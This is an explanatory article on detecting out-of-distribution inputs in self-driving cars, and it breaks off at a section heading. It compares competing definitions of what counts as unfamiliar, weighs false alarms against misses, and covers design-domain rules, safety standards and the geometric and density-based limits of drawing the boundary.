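# Out-of-distribution inputs for self-driving cars: what counts as one, and how false alarms trade off against misses

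## What does "out of distribution" mean for a car that has learned to drive?

A self-driving car relies on models trained on recorded driving. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data such a model learned from, and an in-distribution (ID) input is similar to that data. A model's test results hold only for inputs like the ones in the test. On other inputs, the model may still do well, or it may fail with no outward sign. Researchers have therefore built OOD detectors, programs that run alongside the driving models and raise an alarm when an input looks unfamiliar. "Unlike" is imprecise, and Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no generally agreed definition, but the loose one is enough to start with.

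A driver will rarely meet a mattress that has slid off a van and now lies across the middle lane of a motorway, but such hazards are common across a whole country. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) cites the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research body, which attributed more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014 to road debris.

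### From a camera frame to the steering wheel

The mattress first appears in the system as part of a camera frame, a grid of numbers for colour and brightness. Many cars also carry other sensors. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supplies 3D shape, cameras supply meaning, such as the text of a sign or the colour of a traffic light, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust.

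In the traditional modular design, four stages then follow. Perception turns the sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position and a category such as car, pedestrian or lane marking. Prediction estimates where moving objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes much the same chain as sense, understand, decide and act, and places the learned components in the "understand" and "decide" stages. Control often uses a conventional feedback formula to steer the car along the planned path.

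Now suppose the perception model has no category for mattresses and labels this one as road surface. The prediction stage then has no object to work on, and the planner receives a list that shows an empty lane, so it holds 110 km/h. Every stage after perception worked correctly on the list it received.

An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one network, or several trained together, to turn sensor data into a driving command or a planned path. According to Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, the term once meant a network that went straight from camera image to steering angle, whereas many current systems keep internal structure such as a top-down map of the surroundings. They are still end-to-end because training tunes all of that structure for the final plan. For the mattress, this design removes one weak point, the object list that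 discards anything without a category. It also makes the error harder to locate, because there may be no list that shows the mattress labeled "road surface" instead of "obstacle".

Developers build the vision-language-action (VLA) models of 2025 and 2026 by taking a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, and training it to drive. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the language model receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. It writes a short explanation linking what is in the scene to a driving decision, then a coarse version of the path. A second network turns this output into 64 precise waypoints covering about six seconds of driving. In road tests, the whole process took 99 milliseconds. A 2026 successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, is about three times the size of NVIDIA's earlier 10-billion-parameter models. It runs in the cloud, where developers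 use it to train smaller models that fit in a car.

Systems on the road mix these designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one with a fast encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model built with Google's Gemini. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's path. The fast encoder is for situations such as an object appearing from behind a parked car, when "milliseconds really matter", as Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

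A vision-language model was probably trained on thousands of pictures of mattresses, though few of them on motorways. So whether the mattress is unfamiliar can depend on which part of the car we consider, and on whether general web images count as its training data. Larger models have not solved the problem. *Alpamayo-R1* describes end-to-end systems that learn by imitating drivers as still brittle in rare, dangerous situations, where examples are sparse, and NVIDIA gives this as its reason for building the model.

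### Training data, and why an unfamiliar input still gets an answer

Perception models train on frames in which people or software have marked the objects, and imitation-based planners train on recordings of how someone drove. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs closely match these examples. Developers then measure performance on recordings they held back from training.

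A good score on held-back recordings is evidence of how the car will drive tomorrow only if tomorrow's inputs come from the same source. More precisely, the training inputs and the later inputs must be independent draws from one probability distribution, so that P_train = P_test. This is the "distribution" in "out of distribution". Hodge and colleagues call the requirement that the inputs match in this way the closed-world assumption. Sinha and colleagues call the assumption "often unrealistic", and it can easily fail on a motorway, where seasons and road layouts change and objects fall off vans.

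Developers can record more debris, but only up to a point. *HazardNet* (2023), a project on debris detection, lists the difficulties. Debris is so rare that recording it takes a great deal of driving, and the recording car has to stop or swerve near it, which is dangerous. Debris also varies endlessly. About two thirds of it is vehicle parts, unsecured cargo and trailers that have come loose, and "unsecured cargo" covers anything a person might put on a roof rack, so a dataset with fifty mattresses may still have no ladder. Sinha and colleagues add that a model can fail on rare inputs even when the distribution has not changed, because a finite sample contained too few of them.

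The car's own driving can also produce unfamiliar inputs. When an imitation-trained planner drifts slightly off the path a human would have taken, it reaches a position that is rare in the recordings, and its next output is a little worse. Guan and colleagues describe how such errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something.

When the assumption fails, the network does not stop. It is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and any frame of the right size will go through them and produce an output. A typical classifier ends with a formula called softmax. The network computes a raw score z for each category it has, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

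p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1 across the known categories, so if "mattress" is not one of them, it gets no probability. Suppose the frame yields raw scores of 6 for road surface, 2 for pedestrian and 1 for car (invented numbers). Softmax then gives road surface about 98%. That figure depends only on the differences between the scores. The formula doesn't measure how similar the frame is to the training data, and a grey, flat, rectangular object may well look enough like tarmac to push one score far above the rest.

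Nekrasov and colleagues tested something close to this on real roads. They drove a car with a 128-beam lidar past objects absent from the training data. They had placed most of these objects themselves, such as a computer monitor, but came across a few by chance, including a bucket on a highway. The models they tried did well on ordinary scenes but poorly on these objects, which they tended to assign to known categories with high confidence. Some unfamiliar inputs instead produce nearly flat probabilities, which a detector can use as one signal, but high confidence doesn't guarantee that an input is familiar.

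### The operational design domain

A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to operate. The ODD is easy to confuse with the range of conditions covered by the training data, but the two can differ. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, lets the manufacturer set the ODD's limits and lists conditions a car must recognise, including rain and snow, time of day, fog, lane markings and type of road. A car that reaches the edge of its ODD must bring itself to a safe stop. The regulation also includes debris and lost cargo among the things a car must handle within its ODD. The mattress on a dry, well-marked motorway at noon is therefore inside the ODD but quite possibly outside anything the perception model learned. Hodge and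 colleagues make the same point with traffic signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside it, and the model may still fail to recognise it.

### What a detector does

An OOD detector takes an input, which may be the raw frame or an intermediate result inside the network, and computes a number called the OOD score. A higher score means the input is less familiar. There are many formulas for the score, and they measure quite different things. If the score is below a threshold that engineers chose beforehand, the car keeps driving. If it is above the threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the car switches to a fallback, which may be to slow down, ask a remote helper, pull over or stop where it is.

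A fallback still involves driving, so it has its own risks. Under the EU regulation, a car making a safe stop should normally aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from 110 km/h at that rate takes almost 120 metres and more than seven seconds, and other drivers may not expect it.

Each input either is or is not OOD, and the detector either raises an alarm or does not, which gives four outcomes.

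| Input | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| OOD (the mattress) | Hit (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| In-distribution (ordinary traffic) | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass (true negative) |

Two rates summarise the table. "Positive" here always means "flagged as OOD". Some papers treat familiar inputs as the positives instead, so figures from different papers can be compared only after checking which definition each one uses.

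- **True-positive rate (TPR)** = hits / (hits + misses), the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags.
- **False-positive rate (FPR)** = false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes), the share of in-distribution inputs that it wrongly flags.

If a test set has 100 OOD frames and 10,000 ordinary ones, and a detector flags 90 of the OOD frames and 500 of the ordinary ones, its true positive rate (TPR) is 90% and its false positive rate (FPR) is 5%. Each rate is calculated from only one of the two groups, so neither depends on how common OOD inputs are on the road.

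Lowering the threshold can only add alarms, and some of the extra ones will usually be false. The best version of *TRIM* (2026), a monitor for a network that locates objects in 3D, raised false alarms on 24% of the cases it should have ignored when its threshold was set to catch half of those it should have flagged. When the threshold was set to catch 95%, it raised false alarms on 76%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for detectors, points out that a deployed detector works at a single threshold.

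A miss is an error in classifying the input, and it doesn't always cause harm. The detector may fail to flag the mattress while the planner still steers around it. A hit can also end badly if the alarm comes too late or the fallback is a bad one. The law already addresses false alarms, at least for the ODD boundary. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for cars that park themselves. If such a car only appears to leave its ODD, for instance because of a brief positioning error, it may continue once the system has confirmed that it is still inside.

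### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Cars also have hazard alarms, which warn that the car is about to hit something or do something else unsafe. Studies of "safety monitors" sometimes conflate these with OOD alarms, which warn that the input is unfamiliar. The simplest hazard alarm uses time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. With the mattress 100 metres ahead and the car at 110 km/h, that is a little over three seconds, and the calculation doesn't depend on identifying the object.

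How unfamiliar an object is may not match how dangerous it is. A mattress on the grass verge is just as unfamiliar as one in the road, but it endangers nobody. A family car braking hard in front is dangerous, even though it is among the most familiar sights in the training data.

Some engineers prefer to rely on the hazard alarm. Waymo runs a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and blocks any that risks a collision. Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*. They consider novelty only a rough proxy for risk, because using it assumes that a network always does badly in certain situations, which may not be true. Their system surrounds each detected object with a zone of risk, scores the network's planned path against those zones, and switches to a second, rule-guided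 planner when the path is too risky. In simulated crossings where other vehicles ran a red light, it had 89% fewer collisions than the network alone.

That is a good result in unfamiliar situations, but it is little evidence of how well OOD detectors work, because the alarm didn't measure unfamiliarity. The simulator also supplied information that a real car would have to estimate, namely the other vehicles' true speeds and whether each was an emergency vehicle. A hazard alarm that relies on perception's list of objects will miss whatever is missing from that list. If perception has classified the mattress as road surface, the alarm won't detect a collision on the planned path. A check on raw lidar distances might still detect the mattress.

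In other cases there is nothing to hit, as in Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire ahead with the drivable lanes clear. A check for collisions alone would let the car drive past the flames, and Waymo relies on its vision-language model to prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

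## Which definitions compete, and do they pick out the same inputs?

Two engineers could agree on every fact about a mattress on the motorway and still disagree about whether it is out of distribution (OOD), because at least five definitions are in use. Some are based on where the data came from, and others on how a model or a whole car performs. The choice of definition affects a detector's published hit rate and false-alarm rate because it determines which inputs the testers label OOD.

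### Data from a different distribution

The distribution definition takes the term literally. Let x be an input, such as a camera frame, and y the right answer for it, such as the objects in the frame. Training examples come from a joint distribution P_train(x, y). Later data are OOD if they come from a different one:

P_test(x, y) ≠ P_train(x, y)

This is the formal statement in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, and Sinha and colleagues use it as one of two perspectives on the problem. The distribution can change in several ways:

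- In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Night frames look different from day frames, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian.
- In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same, as when a pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians.
- In concept shift, as Hodge and colleagues define it, p(x) stays the same while p(y | x) changes, so the same image now needs a different answer. A road marking that acquires a new legal meaning would be a case.

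Researchers also use these terms inconsistently. Sinha and colleagues use "concept shift" for any fundamental change in the process that generates the data, such as when a drone's motors wear out and its learned model of its own motion becomes wrong. Hodge and colleagues count the appearance of a new class as label shift, although a class absent from training has no earlier p(x | y) to compare with.

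A bigger difficulty is that a distribution describes a collection of data, but a car has to judge one frame at a time. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that the probability that an input x came from outside the familiar data depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), where p(x) is how common x is in the familiar data. Developers can try to estimate p(x) from recordings, but to estimate p(x | OOD) they would need to know what the unfamiliar data look like.

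A toy example from the same paper shows why the top half matters, since rarity among the familiar data doesn't determine where an input came from. Familiar and OOD values are equally common, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The familiar curve is centred on 0 and the OOD curve on 2. A value of −3 is very rare among the familiar data, but it is almost certainly familiar because it is far rarer among the OOD data. A value of 1.5 is much more common among the familiar data than −3, yet it has about a 73% probability of being OOD.

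### An object the model has no class for

Most research on road obstacles uses the unknown-class definition. If Y_train is the list of classes the model learned, an input is OOD when its right answer is not on the list:

y ∉ Y_train

Under semantic shift, an input is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe this as the mainstream meaning of OOD detection. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, apply it to roads. They count an obstacle as OOD if it falls outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a dataset of labelled street images. They call an odd-looking vehicle an "anomaly" instead, because the model has a class for vehicles.

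The definition deliberately leaves out night, rain and new cities. Developers want a model to cope with such changes, and Yang and colleagues call research on detecting them controversial for that reason. Li, Lu and colleagues add that networks are designed to give the same outputs when appearance changes, so those outputs are a poor signal of such changes. Still, a car may need warnings about both new categories and changes in appearance. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as two independent axes, semantic shift and covariate shift. A system that has never learned about bicycles needs a detector for semantic shift. A system deployed at night needs one for covariate shift, because its performance may drop even though every category is familiar.

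A person can usually tell whether an input meets this definition by looking at the picture, but the verdict depends on a list of classes the developer chose. A new type of traffic sign belongs to an unknown class if the model has a separate class for each type, but not if it has a single class called "traffic sign". A vision-language model has no fixed list and may well produce the word "mattress", so it is hard to say what an unknown class would be for the newest driving models.

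### Conditions outside the design domain

Safety engineers often start from the operational design domain. An input x is OOD if x ∉ C, where C is the set of inputs that can arise inside that domain. Hodge and colleagues treat OOD detection as a way to tell when a system has left the domain.

A car can check many of these conditions from its position, the clock or a rain sensor, without interpreting an image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor of this kind, built for an aircraft that finds the runway by camera. The monitor tests whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within set ranges, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees either way. Engineers can verify and certify fixed rules like these much more easily than a learned detector.

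The mattress was inside the domain but probably missing from the training data. Training data can also fall outside the domain. When Dario and colleagues checked their 12,212 training images against their own design domain, only about 64% were inside it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore distinguishes "in-ODD" inputs, which are within the defined input space, from "in-distribution" inputs, which fit what the component is meant to do.

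Some engineers now set the limits of the domain by measurement. *When and How Severely* (2026) sets a separate sensor-noise limit for each driving scenario, based on how the planner in vision-language-action driving models behaves under noise. A single limit for all scenarios was too strict in four of six. Limits set this way depend on the model, so a software update could change them.

### Inputs the model gets wrong

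Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose leaving the training data out of the definition altogether. Write f(x) for the model's output and Ω(x) for the right answer. The model's scope is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Under one definition, an input is "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong. The argument is that a runtime monitor exists to stop wrong outputs, so researchers should grade it on how many it stops. On this view, the monitor should raise an alarm for a familiar input that the model gets wrong, but not for an unfamiliar one that it handles correctly. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, adopts this definition, partly to avoid arguing about what counts as out-of-distribution. Other papers treat detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting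 errors as separate tasks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, uses "misclassification detection" for finding errors on familiar data.

Guérin and colleagues call their definition unambiguous, which is nearly true for a classifier. For a model that locates objects, someone still has to decide how closely a prediction must match the true location to count as correct. Dario and colleagues counted a predicted runway box as correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two covered. At the usual threshold of 50%, the same network would have had a larger scope on the same images.

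### Inputs that lead the car to a bad decision

Sinha and colleagues think roboticists should consider the whole system, not just a single model. One of their examples is a delivery drone whose object detector fails on unfamiliar things. If the detector misses an unfamiliar bird far away, probably nothing happens, but if it misses a tree close by, the drone may crash.

They give no formula, but the idea can be written as a comparison of costs. Let cost(a) be the expected harm if the system acts on output a in its current situation. An input then matters when

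cost(f(x)) − cost(Ω(x)) > ε

where ε is the extra harm the designers are prepared to tolerate. Because the cost depends on the situation, the same frame can matter at 110 km/h and not at 20. It also depends on what came before. A car usually meets one kind of weather on a trip, so its errors tend to arrive in runs, and Sinha and colleagues ask how many missed detections in a row a system can survive.

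This definition is closest to what passengers and pedestrians care about. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires both knowing the right answer and predicting the consequences.

### The region diagram

Hodge and colleagues combine several of these ideas in one diagram. The outer region, W, is everything the system could encounter in the world. W contains C, the design domain, and C contains M, the part of the domain that the trained model covers. M has gaps scattered through it, each marked B.

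Of the two traffic signs from the previous section, the Chinese one is in W but outside C, and the rare European one is in C but outside M. Hodge and colleagues add a third sign, which is in a gap, B. The developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and with those settings the model never learned this sign. More data would probably help with the rare sign, but the third one may need a different model or training procedure. For a car meant to drive anywhere, C is as large as W, so no sign is outside the design domain.

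The picture is useful, but its terms are inconsistent. Hodge and colleagues describe M as in-distribution for the model, then call the gaps inside it OOD with respect to the model. Guérin and colleagues would call the same gaps in-distribution errors. The picture also has no place for an input outside M that the model happens to get right. Dario and colleagues drew a version that does, by making the model's scope a separate region that only partly overlaps the in-distribution region. They placed the in-distribution region entirely inside the design domain, and made their own data fit by deleting the 36% of training images that fell outside that domain.

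### Five cases

We can compare the definitions using an invented car that regulators have approved for daytime driving in Germany, including through roadworks. Its developers recorded their training data in Germany, mostly around midday. One model labels objects with the 19 Cityscapes classes, which include "person", "pole" and "vegetation" but not traffic cones. A second model reads signs and traffic lights.

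1. The owner ships the car to China, where it meets a speed-limit sign. Chinese speed limits use the same red ring and black number as German ones, and the model reads it correctly.
2. On a country road in Germany, the car passes a rare sign warning of migrating toads, which the model takes for a different animal warning.
3. Low sun shines straight into the camera, the model reads a red light as switched off, and the car drives on.
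4. A carnival-goer steps into the road in a green inflatable dinosaur costume, and the model labels the costume as vegetation at the roadside.
5. Widely spaced cones close a lane. The model labels them as poles, and the planner steers between two of them.

| Case | Different distribution | Unknown class | Outside design domain | Model wrong | Decision suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese speed-limit sign | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
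| Rare toad sign | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Low sun on a red light | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian in a costume | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lane closed by cones | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

No two columns match, and none of the five inputs is OOD under every definition. The person in the costume is arguably in the most danger, but counts as in-distribution under the first three definitions. Germany has carnivals, so the source of the recordings does produce people in costumes, though very rarely. A person in a costume is still a person, and the car is allowed to use the street. The Chinese sign, by contrast, is clearly outside the design domain but causes no harm, at least in this one case.

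Some of these verdicts could easily change. If the manufacturer had excluded roadworks, the cones would be outside the design domain. If the next version of the model had a class for cones, they would no longer be unknown, but the car might still drive into the closed lane, because it is the arrangement of the cones that marks the lane as closed. Anyone who reads "distribution" loosely, as "what the recordings actually contain", would classify the toad sign and the costume as OOD, much as Hodge and colleagues do with their rare sign.

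### How a perfect OOD detector does at catching errors

Guérin and colleagues also measured how closely OOD labels match model errors. They used three standard collections of images, each 32 pixels across: CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which show everyday objects and animals, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. They used each collection in turn as the familiar data and paired it with nine OOD sets. Three sets held images of classes the network had not learned, three held familiar images that the researchers had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three held images altered by adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to make a network fail. They tested the resulting 27 OOD datasets with two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, for a total of 54 trials.

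They then used their knowledge of which images were OOD to simulate a perfect detector, which flagged every OOD image and nothing else. They measured how well these flags matched the network's errors using recall and precision. Recall is the share of the errors that the detector flagged, and precision is the share of flagged images on which the network was wrong.

On unknown classes, precision was always 1, because a network cannot correctly classify an image from a class it doesn't have. Median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these trials a perfect OOD detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar kinds of images. On altered images and attacks, the detector missed a larger share of the errors, and precision also dropped markedly because the detector often rejected images that the network had classified correctly.

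Even the figure of 0.93 probably overstates how well OOD detection would catch errors on the road, because recall depends on the mix of images in the test. The ResNet got 93.7% of the ordinary CIFAR10 test images right. If it classifies 10,000 of those and 10,000 images of unknown classes, it makes about 630 errors on the ordinary images and 10,000 on the others, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. If only 100 images in 10,000 are of unknown classes, the network makes about 624 errors on the ordinary images and 100 on the others, and the same detector catches 14%.

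The researchers also compared six real monitors across the 54 trials, and the ranking depended on the task. Outside-the-Box, which flags an image when values inside the network leave the range seen in training, caught the most errors but was not the best at catching OOD images. Networks misclassify some of their own training images, and a monitor that learns what is normal from those images will learn to accept mistakes. Leaving out the misclassified images raised a simple monitor's average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77, while its average precision stayed at 0.68.

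### What later work has made of it

These experiments date from 2022 and involved no driving. Later studies support the central finding, though they also mostly used images unrelated to driving. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100 in two ways. One version was better at detecting OOD images (handwritten digits) but worse at detecting its own errors on familiar images. They propose giving each input two scores, one for unfamiliarity and one for likely error, and accepting the model's answer only if the input passes on both.

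Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet also worked on the runway study by Dario and colleagues, which is more moderate than the 2022 paper and treats monitors for the design domain, OOD inputs and model scope as complementary. The runway detector was wrong on about 20% of ordinary test images. Each monitor alone caught roughly a fifth of those errors, and all three together caught about half. But the three together also rejected many images that the detector had gotten right, amounting to 31% of all the images.

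The study then added noise, blur, fog and brightness changes to the images, and the model-scope monitor did badly. With the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images, and the model-scope monitor caught only about 6% of those errors. Dario and colleagues explain that it relies on values inside the network, which the noise also disturbs. The OOD monitor, which measures simple properties such as brightness and the amount of edges, caught every error, but the published figures imply that it rejected every image, including the 18% that the detector got right. Dario and colleagues accept this because, they say, such corruption is rare in practice.

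"Out of model scope" has acquired a second meaning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) use it for an input in which the network has failed to find enough features relevant to its task, such as runway edges. A monitor can check for this during a flight without knowing the right answer.

### The case for keeping the OOD view

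A car on the road has no access to the right answer, Ω(x). If it did, it would not need the model. Dario and colleagues call the model's scope "purely theoretical" for this reason. The car can at least estimate how unfamiliar the current frame is, using the frame itself and whatever its developers stored about the training data.

Guérin and colleagues treat OOD and out-of-model-scope as two ways of grading a monitor, and the same monitor can be graded both ways. Developers have labelled recordings, so they can count the model's errors in the laboratory even though the car cannot do so on the road. But a monitor that catches the errors in those recordings may miss errors on something new. Guérin and colleagues seem to accept this, since they recommend including OOD images in tests that grade monitors on errors. Choosing those images requires deciding what counts as OOD, so the uncertainty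 about where to draw the boundary remains. Their paper illustrates this uncertainty with a set of photographs brightened step by step.

A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes is still right one time in ten. If alarms are judged by whether the model made an error, an alarm on one of those lucky frames is a false alarm. A safety engineer could reasonably call it correct, because a lucky guess is no reason to trust the model on the next frame. Guérin and colleagues mention a definition that would deal with this, under which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a level the user has chosen. Luck averages out over a set, but the definition no longer applies to a single frame, which may be all the car has to go on.

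On balance, the error-based definition looks like the better way to grade a monitor, provided the test includes unfamiliar inputs. Unfamiliarity is still one of the few things a monitor can estimate while driving. Unlike the definitions based on error and unfamiliarity, the system-level view accounts for how much an error matters.

### The wording of the safety standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published two documents on this subject for road vehicles. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. According to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), the standard defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from "functional insufficiencies" of the intended function or its implementation. These are shortcomings of the design rather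 than broken parts. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), engineers using the standard define the design domain, look for "triggering conditions" that could expose an insufficiency, and build test scenarios in which a triggering condition leads to unintended behaviour. In the low-sun case above, the sun is the triggering condition, the misread light is the result of the insufficiency, and driving through the red light is the unintended behaviour.

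The second document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is specific to AI. According to its abstract, it addresses the risk of "undesired safety-related behaviour at the vehicle level" due to, among other things, "output insufficiencies" of AI elements.

Both formulations concern the AI's output and the vehicle's resulting behavior, so they are closest to the model-scope definition and the system-level view. All of this applies only within the design domain. *When and How Severely* combines these ideas in a rule with two parts, and a scenario passes only if it meets both. The first part limits noise, which the paper matches to the ISO 21448 clause on triggering conditions. The second caps how often noise may lead to the two most severe of six grades of outcome, which the paper matches to the clause on acceptable risk. This rule doesn't treat unfamiliar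 inputs differently, so the pedestrian in the dinosaur costume would count as a hazard no matter how many dinosaurs the training data contained.

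## Why is the boundary hard to draw near the edge of the training data?

Even after choosing a definition of OOD, engineers have to decide where the familiar inputs end. A photograph of a coral reef is plainly unlike anything in a driving dataset, but a wet road twenty minutes after sunset is harder to classify if the developers recorded mostly by day and a little at night. This difficulty has several causes, and collecting more data removes only some of them.

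### Conditions change by degrees

Guérin and colleagues illustrate the problem by brightening the CIFAR10 test images in steps. Their ResNet's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. Even the last figure is well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, and no step marks the point where the images become OOD. For the brightened OOD set in their own experiments, they used a factor of 3, though someone stricter could have used 2.

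Single images don't follow the average either. In their examples, the network still recognises one cat at factor 4 but mistakes one frog for a ship with no brightening. At the bright end, the correct label itself becomes doubtful, and they ask whether one washed-out image of a dog should still be labelled "dog".

Daylight fades gradually at dusk, falling roughly a hundredfold in the half hour or so after sunset. An engineer can set a limit at some light level, but the model will do about equally well just above and just below it. The same is true of limits on rain and fog, which also thicken gradually. Separate limits for each condition can also miss bad combinations. A model may cope with dusk alone and with light rain alone, yet fail on headlights reflected in wet tarmac at dusk.

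Asking people to decide which images are OOD doesn't help much. Guérin and colleagues describe a benchmark that kept only the images that two annotators independently judged to be OOD. This makes the test cleaner but leaves out the disputed images, which are the ones near the boundary.

### Ordinary test images fall outside the training data

Geometry seems to offer a more objective test. We can treat each input as a point, with one coordinate for every number in it. The convex hull of the training set is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. In two dimensions it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. Formally, a new point x is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of training points:

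x = Σ_i w_i x_i, with every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i w_i = 1

For two quantities, such as speed and outside temperature, this gives a usable boundary. Images have far more coordinates, and there the test breaks down. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of N earlier ones unless N exceeds about

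2^(d/2) / d

The theorem applies in the limit of a very large number of dimensions. As a rough guide, 100 dimensions would require about 11 trillion examples, and a CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions.

The boundary is hard to draw because nearly everything in high dimensions is close to the edge, as an appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. The outermost 5% of the radius holds about 10% of a disc's area, but 99.4% of a 100-dimensional ball's volume. A new point from the same source will nearly always lie beyond all earlier points in some direction.

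Balestriero and colleagues also checked real images. They randomly picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 numbers that a pretrained network computes for each image, then counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (web photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

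These test images are the standard example of in-distribution data, and networks classify them well, so being outside the hull is a poor predictor of whether a model will fail. Guérin and colleagues conclude that only the training examples themselves are unambiguously in-distribution.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes part of this. He compressed the activity in a network's last hidden layer into a few dimensions and found that most test images lay inside the hull in that smaller space. Whether an image is "inside" therefore depends on which space is used. But the two papers agree that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion, which is the point that matters for a car.

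The convex hull test also wrongly accepts some images that no camera would record. For example, a half-and-half blend of two training images, one of a motorway and one of a car park, is inside the hull because it is a weighted average of them.

### Rarity depends on the scale

An input can also be called OOD when its probability density in the training data is low. This density depends on the scale used to measure the input, because density is probability per unit of that scale.

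Suppose x is the brightness of a patch of road relative to the average, and the recordings follow the density

p(x) = exp(−x), for x > 0

This is highest at x = 0, so the darkest patches look the most normal. Now let an engineer record y = ln x instead, which is reasonable because people judge brightness by ratios. The density of y is

p(y) = exp(−x) · x, where x = exp(y)

The extra factor x appears because the logarithm stretches out the region near zero and spreads the same probability more thinly there. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at y = 0, which is x = 1. Three patches show the effect:

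| Brightness x | Density of x | Density of ln x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (almost black) | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 1 (average) | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 5 (glare) | 0.007 | 0.034 |

Both scales carry the same information about the road, but an alarm that triggers at any density below 0.02 flags the glare and not the black patch on the first scale, and the black patch and not the glare on the second.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this is general. For a continuous, reversible change of scale f,

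p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |det(∂f/∂x)|

where the denominator measures how much f stretches space around x. Under mild conditions, someone can choose f so that every input receives whatever density they like. They can also choose it so that all inputs have equal density and nothing looks unusual. The result holds even if a developer knows the true density exactly, so it is not a complaint about poorly trained models, and it applies to any detector that relies on density alone.

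Le Lan and Dinh point out that image processing, such as high-dynamic-range merging or downsampling, already transforms data in ways that nobody designed with anomaly detection in mind. A firmware update to a car's camera could change which frames count as rare even if nothing on the road changes.

The density ratio from the previous section avoids the problem because the stretching factor cancels, but it still requires a guess about the unusual inputs. Le Lan and Dinh consider the ratio an improvement because it at least makes that guess explicit.

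### Rare inputs can still belong

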